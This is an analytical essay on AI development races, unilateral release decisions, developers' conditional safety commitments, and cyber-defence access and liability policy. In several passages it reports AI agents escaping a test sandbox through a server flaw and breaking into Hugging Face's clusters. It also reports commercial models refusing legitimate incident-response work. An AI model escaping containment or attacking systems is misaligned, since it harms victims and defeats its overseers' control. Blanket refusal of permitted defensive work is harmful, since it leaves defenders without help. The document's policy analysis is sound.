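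Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their reasoning can be extended to a more hostile rival. If the second team had an enmity of 1, the leader's success would be worth nothing to it, so it would accept any risk for a chance to win. The leader could stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.3, so the careless rival would raise the risk of disaster from 40% to 70% even if it lost the race.

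The model leaves out differences in how much each team would lose from a failure, because a disaster is worth 0 to every team, whoever causes it. Developers may therefore race dangerously even when they all have the same amount to lose.

### When one laboratory has less to lose

In an invented case with unequal failure costs, two laboratories want a $100 million prize, perhaps a large contract. Each can release its model at once or test it first. Testing cuts a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 50% to 20%, and its chance of a serious failure from 10% to 1%, whether or not it wins. A failure costs the careful laboratory $1 billion and the reckless one $100 million.

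| | Rush | Test first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning the prize | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a failure | 10% | 1% |
| Average result for the careful laboratory | −$50 million | $10 million |
| Average result for the reckless laboratory | $40 million | $19 million |

The reckless laboratory rushes while the careful one runs tests, although both face the same odds and want the same prize. Rushing adds 30 percentage points to the chance of winning, worth $30 million, and 9 points to the chance of failing. Rushing is therefore worthwhile for any laboratory that would lose less than about $333 million by failing. This would include a company that could not pay for the harm it did, even if its failure cost the public billions.

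In this example, the careful laboratory would only make things worse for the public by rushing to beat the reckless one. Either laboratory can fail whether or not it wins, so the chance of at least one failure would rise from about 11% to 19%.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner's model is dangerous, which can change the answer. Suppose one of the two laboratories always wins. If the careful one tests, it wins 20% of the time with a 1% risk, and the reckless one wins 80% of the time with a 10% risk. The average risk is then 8.2%. If the careful laboratory rushes, the risk is 10% whoever wins. But if it could test just enough to win 40% of the time with a 3% risk, the average would fall to 7.2%. Going faster can therefore lower the average risk, provided the careful laboratory stays much safer than its rival.

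Anyone who uses this argument to defend a faster release therefore has to show that the danger comes mainly from whoever wins. That may be true of an AI powerful enough to give its owner lasting control over everyone else, but it isn't true of many present dangers. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and competitors would not have prevented that by moving faster or slower.

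Better safety technology can also lead developers to take more risks. Suppose that a new method cuts every failure rate in the example by 70%, to 3% for rushing and 0.3% for testing. The careful laboratory would now make $20 million on average by rushing and $17 million by testing, so it would rush, and its chance of failure would rise from 1% to 3%. In later race models by Robert Trager and co-authors, safer technology can also encourage risk-taking. The public may still benefit. In this example, the chance of at least one failure would fall from about 11% to 6%, because the reckless laboratory was already rushing. But if both laboratories had been careful before, both would switch to rushing, and the chance would rise from 2% to 6%.

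A developer can keep training its next model while it tests or withholds the current one, so testing need not be lost time, as it is in the invented case. Anthropic continued to release new models after it limited access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but said that only trusted testers would initially get the model's most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies were hoping to sell shares to the public at the time. A developer that withholds a dangerous ability can lose sales and still keep its technical lead. Stopping training, as some advocates of caution want, would be a much harder sacrifice.

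### One misjudgement is enough

A dangerous model can also get out when nobody is racing and every developer means well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider a group whose members each want to do what is best for everyone, and can each take some action without the others' consent. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one of them misjudges it. When N members each have a probability p of making that mistake independently, the chance that at least one does so is

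1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When several laboratories could each make the same dangerous release, the public's safety depends on the most optimistic one. If five laboratories each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging the release as safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten laboratories, it is 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, the four governments thought to know how it worked had all kept the secret. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim to know whether this was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made one in 1859, when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for sport and, as he put it, "a touch of home". Many other people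 could have released rabbits there but had not.

A reckless laboratory makes the problem worse. If four of the five laboratories each have a 10% chance of releasing the model and the fifth has a 50% chance, the risk that at least one releases it rises from 41% to 67%. These figures assume that the laboratories make mistakes independently, but laboratories that share evidence may make the same ones. If all five relied on one test and always misread it together, the risk would be 10%, but each misreading would lead all five to release the model.

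The same arithmetic applies to an agreement that works only if everyone joins. If a pause needs all five laboratories in a group to join, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is again 41%.

A laboratory may release a dangerous model because it believes somebody else will do so anyway. In the original example, the chance that at least one of the other four releases it is 34%, so this belief would be wrong about two-thirds of the time, and acting on it would make the release certain.

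Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, four people each estimate an action's value with a typical error of 1. They do best if each acts only when their own estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. The group could also take a vote. The 2016 version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, cites American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

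Critics think the curse is less general than its name suggests. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw in any group of agents, since people who know about the problem can allow for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the 2016 paper concedes that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have been outvoted if his colleagues with access to them had voted on whether to leak them.

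The 2016 paper replies that people may remember the successes of lone rebels better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Neither reply shows how often a lone developer is right. But a laboratory that wrongly holds back a model can still release it later, while nobody can recall a published one, so wrongly releasing a model is the worse mistake.

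### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards the company requires before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. If another leading developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

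To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly admit that it is adjusting its safeguards, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI says this last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

OpenAI's reason is the marginal risk of its own release, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. If a reckless company has already given everyone a dangerous ability, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm, because criminals can use the other company's model instead. The logic is sound if criminals can switch easily and the rival's model is just as good. If that model is weaker or harder to use, OpenAI's safeguards will still stop some criminals who couldn't do the same harm with the rival's model.

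Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. OpenAI put the point more bluntly in its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, writing that "we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than a rival's sets a weak minimum, because that minimum falls if the rival's safeguards get worse. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 90 and a reckless company's 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective. The only other requirement is that OpenAI itself judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and that judgement becomes easier to reach once the reckless company has made the ability widely available.

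*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces a similar clause through several versions of Anthropic's policy. In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also urge the US government to act.

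The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, in the July revision, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would fall behind and could no longer do useful work on safety.

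Other executives have made the same argument. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before a rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would instead rely on arguments that it itself found reasonable.

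Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, were also critical at first. They feared that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If the company had paused, governments and the public would have seen that it took a danger seriously enough to lose money over it. They would pay less attention to a published report that the risk was too high if the company continued anyway. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Eleven had adopted similar safety frameworks since 2023, many of them modelled on Anthropic's.

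They became more positive after examining the details. The old promise had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a danger threshold, because admitting it could have triggered a costly pause. They already doubted that the company would ever have paused, and thought it better for the company to be honest about that. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on its models' overall risk, although it largely judges its own progress.

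Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards for future dangers and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change makes little difference if companies know what the others are doing. If they don't, two companies that would both accept strict safeguards could each wait for the other, and neither would adopt them.

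Conditional promises can also raise standards. Anthropic has said it will make a significant effort to match a competitor that develops a more effective safeguard, if the cost is comparable. One careful company could then improve safeguards at several others, as long as they could see what it had done and afford to copy it.

One measure that Anthropic no longer promises to take unilaterally is security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. This matters to anyone who wants careful companies to move faster to beat China. If a company is a year ahead but a foreign spy agency copies its model a week after training ends, the company's lead lasts only a week, and the agency can run the model without any safeguards.

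### What withholding a discovery can buy

In late 2026 two leading developers had to decide what to do with a dangerous discovery. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered ways to weaken certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the problem lies in the mathematics of these methods, a software patch cannot fix it and users have to move to different systems. The companies said that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses and that the public faces no immediate threat.

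They told the US government promptly, but have not published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Anthropic does publish some of this work. In July it had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the results let other researchers check and build on them at little risk. Publishing the December methods, however, could have helped people break systems that the public still relies on.

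Goldwasser, a prize-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and she warns that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories". If American companies stopped looking for weaknesses, others could still find them, and defenders might learn of them only after an attack. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in demand for cryptography, though her argument does not depend on that interest.

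The companies' experience partly supports her. They made discoveries of this kind separately within months of each other, so a third company could too. But it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses, and both had stronger models than those available to the public.

Keeping a discovery secret for a while can be useful even if it will eventually get out. Suppose, using invented figures, that five other laboratories each have a 5% chance of making the same discovery in any month. Publishing the methods would give them to all five on the first day. If the methods stay secret, the chance that at least one laboratory makes the discovery within seven months is about 83%, or about 30% if each laboratory's monthly chance is 1%.

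Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the end of June 2027, about seven months after the statement, instead of taking several years. An organisation that started on the same day but took 471 days, the average time hospitals take to deploy a fix, would finish in March 2028. Withholding the methods therefore helps organisations that can use the time much more than those that cannot. It does not protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and can decrypt once it learns how.

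The companies also give up little by this kind of restraint. They can withhold a method without delaying a product or losing customers, and neither gives the other an advantage by staying silent. So although their behaviour is good evidence that competitors can keep a dangerous secret for a time, it gives little reason to think either would accept falling behind.

A pause in the research would have tested that more severely. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared China would steal it, and it is unclear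 whether all of them paused. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the National Security Agency disputes accounts that it asked for a pause.

If the government did ask, each company had less reason to fear that its American rivals would use the pause to overtake it. The request would not have bound a laboratory in China, but a pause would have left China with less to steal. That could have slowed a Chinese laboratory that depended on stolen work, while giving an advantage to one that could make the discovery itself.

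## What could even out the cost of failure?

A pause delays a new ability for everyone, but it doesn't change how much a failed attempt harms a fraudster or a hospital. Other remedies can change this directly by making failure more harmful for criminals or less harmful for defenders, or by making developers who take risks with other people's safety bear more of the losses.

### Making attackers pay

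Banning an account costs a fraudster the price of a new one. The earlier scammer, who loses a $5 account with every failed message, needs one success in 100 to break even. If an identity check forces the scammer to buy stolen documents, raising the price of an account to $50, the scammer needs one success in 11. But if each $50 account survives 100 failed messages before the ban, a failure costs only 50 cents and one success in about 900 is enough. Catching abuse quickly therefore matters as much as checking identities well.

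AI companies have begun to rely more on such checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as moving from restricting what its models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. In its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks individuals who want fewer restrictions on security work for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their business registration number.

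A criminal can get around the check by stealing an approved customer's access. Anthropic therefore requires these customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys. Under this rule, the data thieves who used a stolen key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week unless they also stole the replacement key. Criminals can also switch to a company that doesn't check its customers, or download a model.

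Safeguards can create extra work even for criminals who know how to bypass them, as the forum members found when their tricks repeatedly stopped working. But safeguards also hinder lawful users. Anthropic's publicly available models block most security work because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

When companies share information about attacks, one failed attempt can make an attacker's later attempts fail too. Suppose a scammer sends the same message to 50 companies, one after another. It succeeds at 5% of them, and employees report one in five of the failed attempts. If each company keeps its reports to itself, the scammer succeeds 2.5 times on average. If the first report leads every other company to block the message, the average falls to about 0.26. AI weakens this defence by making it easy to write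 a different message for each company, so companies also need to share details that are harder to change, such as the bank account that receives the money.

Companies may hesitate to share what they know, or may have signed contracts that prevent it. In May 2026 the congressman Josh Gottheimer complained about the terms of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. He argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). President Trump has since ordered national security agencies to set up a programme for sharing threat intelligence with leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

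Police can impose much larger losses than a ban does, as the raid on LockBit showed. But they can rarely reach a gang in a country that tolerates it, and an investigation costs far more than most failed scam messages justify. Police are therefore most effective against the services that many criminals share.

### Making defenders' mistakes cheaper

A defender can tolerate more errors if it can undo them. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to act against computers that seem infected. Each correct decision saves $5,000 on average, and running the system costs $1 per decision. If the system wipes a computer by mistake, the error costs $20,000 in lost work and repairs. If it only disconnects the computer from the network, staff can reconnect it for $200.

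However, some mistakes cannot be undone. If one wrong disconnection in 100 cuts off equipment that a patient depends on and causes $500,000 of harm, the average mistake costs about $5,200. The hospital can avoid most of that cost by requiring a person's approval before the system disconnects such equipment.

| What the system does | Average cost of a mistake | Break-even success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
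| Wipes any suspicious computer | $20,000 | 80% |
| Disconnects any suspicious computer | $5,200 | 51% |
| Disconnects office computers, asks first about treatment equipment | $200 | 4% |

With these invented figures, the hospital could start using a system that was wrong most of the time. It would not want one that was wrong 96% of the time, because staff would soon stop trusting it, but it would no longer have to wait for near-perfect AI. The gain is smaller if disconnecting a computer does less good than wiping it. A system that waits too long can also do irreversible harm, because a thief may copy the patients' records before it acts.

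Human approval is only useful if someone is available to give it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents that broke into the company spread through several of its internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

Updates can go out in stages for the same reason. A company with 10,000 computers could install an update on 100 of them and wait a day before updating the rest. If the update crashes every computer that receives it, the company temporarily loses 100 computers instead of 10,000. But a good update also reaches the other 9,900 a day late, and if an attacker is already using the flaw it fixes, that delay may do more harm than a crash would.

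Some cloud services have a setting that lets users simulate a command before running it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the attacking agent had used this setting for every destructive cloud command. Defenders could make it the default for their own agents.

A hospital can also test a tool on a copy of its network. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes an ARPA-H programme that is putting more than $40 million into tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals. One of its teams is building hospital-scale simulations for testing these tools. But a test environment can fail to contain what is being tested. OpenAI's July test gave its models no direct internet access, only a server from which they could install software. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models got out through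 an unknown flaw in that server.

Faster procurement would get tools that pass these tests to defenders sooner. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to build them for hospitals and water utilities. But buyers in a hurry could install a product that is itself insecure. The same article cites Mandiant, a security company, as finding that the four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, where many security products sit.

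### Getting the tools to defenders first

*Asymmetry by Design*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), proposed "differential access", which means shaping who can use powerful AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. For lower-risk abilities, the report favours open access and active help for important defenders. For medium-risk abilities, developers would control distribution and give certain defenders priority. Developers would withhold the most dangerous abilities by default, but still give a few trusted defenders access first.

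Project Glasswing closely resembles one of the report's suggestions, a small coalition between an AI developer and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic named all three among 11 partners on 7 April 2026. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

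OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was designed to be broader. In April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Approved users get fewer refusals when they look for software flaws, analyse malware or test patches, but OpenAI still blocks requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. In June it began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A business that could not run such a model itself might then benefit from it through its existing security supplier.

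Some obvious defenders were missing from Glasswing at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, the main US civilian cybersecurity agency, had no access to Mythos Preview, although other government agencies did. Companies that supply control systems for power stations and factories were also left out, and Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that they pressed Anthropic to let them in.

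Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June, including some in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Most were suppliers or operators that many others depend on. A former CISA employee argues in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that the programme did nothing for small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives and regional hospitals, which have no security team that could use the model even if they had access.

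The US government then shut out other defenders. In June it barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version with stricter safeguards. The R Street Institute reports that Anthropic paused the rollout of both. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest. Security companies employ many engineers who are not US citizens, so a rule meant to keep a model from foreign attackers can also slow the people writing patches. By late August Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to business customers.

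Selective access also gives AI companies power over the security industry, because they help decide which firms get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new source of competitive advantage. A small security firm that waits months for approval may lose customers to an approved rival, even if its staff are just as trustworthy.

### What the head start achieved

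The programmes found far more flaws than anyone has shown to be fixed. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher, because the count comes from a survey of only some partners. Both figures are for flaws found, not flaws fixed.

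Repairs are easier to track in open-source software, where they have been slow. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of those reports were only weeks old at the time, but repairs were still far behind in November.

In October, Anthropic acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Anthropic (2026) announced free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure. In August, it had created a $35 million fund for open-source security. Both that fund and the $100 million it promised in April consist of credits for using Claude, whereas its direct donations to open-source organisations came to $4 million. Projects can use the credits to produce more AI-written patches, but not to pay people to check them.

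Defenders who got access to Anthropic's models earlier had more time to prepare, but the organisations that needed the most time were often the last to start. On 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, became available for anyone to download. By then, Glasswing's first partners had had access to Mythos Preview for almost seven months, and the June group for five at most. Security teams that joined on 6 October, when Anthropic opened its strongest models to more applicants, had had four weeks.

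Critics disagree about what to do with such a short lead. The National Academies expect controlled access to slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but only temporarily. The R Street Institute thinks tiered access shouldn't be the main strategy because defenders still have to find and patch flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon defend tiered access as a way to gain time, comparing it to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if somebody develops and distributes a vaccine. They want governments to choose the defenders who most need help and pay for engineers to work with them.

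### When safeguards stopped the defenders

Commercial AI models' safeguards can block defenders who lack special access, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Its staff needed a model to read a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attacking agents had done. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

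Forlini reports that the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, so none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company. The team used it to reconstruct the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

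The attackers faced no such obstacle, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test. Hugging Face still wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to change models during an emergency, which a small hospital probably would not have.

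Checking who is asking could reduce the problem. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model to analyse the same malicious program, and ten of them are criminals. Refusing everybody stops the ten criminals but also 990 defenders. If an identity check admits one criminal and rejects 40 defenders, the other 950 defenders get help. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm that criminal can do. Milner and Weinberger, in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, add that no single signal proves good intentions, so a company should also consider which system the user controls and on whose authority.

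OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber. It also tightened the controls on its own test systems, accepting that this would slow its research. Anthropic's expanded programme now explicitly allows incident response and malware analysis at its lowest tier, which is open to individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic had announced plans for the expansion before the attack, so the refusals may not have caused the change.

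The new rules would have helped Hugging Face only if it had applied in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on applications to the lowest tier within two days, and the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Approved users may still meet some refusals, and most must let Anthropic retain their data. So a company that does not want stolen passwords to leave its computers still has a reason to keep an open-weight model ready.

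### Making reckless developers pay

Better tools for Hugging Face would not have made OpenAI pay for the attack. Several proposals would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, including developers who could not afford to do so on their own.

Compulsory insurance can make a judgment-proof company careful. In the earlier example, a company with $1 million in assets bought no precautions against a $100 million accident. Suppose the law required it to insure against the full harm, at a premium equal to the average yearly loss. Without precautions, the premium would be $2 million a year. Each $200,000 precaution would halve the premium, so the company would buy three and pay $250,000 for its insurance.

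This works only if the insurer can tell how careful the company is. If it charged every developer the same premium, the company would save nothing by taking precautions and would again take none. Insurers can base car premiums on long records of crashes, but they have very few records of AI disasters. Some are trying to avoid the risk altogether. Since January 2026, standard forms from the insurance data company Verisk have let American insurers exclude generative AI from business liability policies.

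The example also shows why small companies object. Insurance and precautions together would cost $850,000, which is most of what the company owns but a trivial expense for a company worth billions. A rule requiring $50 million in assets would be harsher. It would lead the company to buy two precautions if it could raise the money, but would shut it out of the market if it could not, however safe its product was. Insurance at least lets a low-risk small company pay a low premium.

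Both rules have precedents in other industries. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Operators of American nuclear power stations must carry $500 million of insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. But US law limits their total liability, so the public would bear much of the cost of the worst accidents.

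Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if nobody can prove the developer was careless. This helps victims who cannot find out what happened inside the company, and gives the developer a reason to take precautions that a court would never think to demand. It does little to deter a company that cannot pay, so it works best with insurance.

Europe has gone furthest in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product, so its maker is liable for defects even without proof of negligence. If the maker is outside the EU, victims can often claim from its importer or representative. But only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. It also exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied as part of a business. The European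 Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

American lawmakers have proposed similar rules. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI products, in some cases without proving negligence. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would have made developers liable when a model injured someone who wasn't using it, if the same conduct by a person would have been negligent or criminal. That bill fits the attack on Hugging Face better than most product laws do, because Hugging Face wasn't using the model that harmed it.

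Licensing applies before anyone is hurt, so it can restrain a company that has nothing to lose in court. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, another Senate bill from September 2025, would bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a government testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge the results, and slow reviews could delay safe models too. Licensing deployment also does little to prevent accidents during testing.

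The two main American laws that have passed require much less, and neither makes developers carry insurance or get a licence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

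California's law also shows how hard it is to protect small firms while deterring judgment-proof ones. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups an expense they could not afford, but start-ups are also the least able to compensate a victim. For a company just above the limit, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A rule based on what a model can do would cover dangerous start-ups without burdening every small company, but someone would first have to test the models.

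Criminals will not buy insurance or apply for a licence, but such requirements can still affect them through the lawful companies whose models they use. A developer that expects to pay for misuse has more reason to monitor its customers and ban criminals quickly. That incentive does not constrain a fraudster who has already downloaded a model, or a developer in a country where victims cannot sue.
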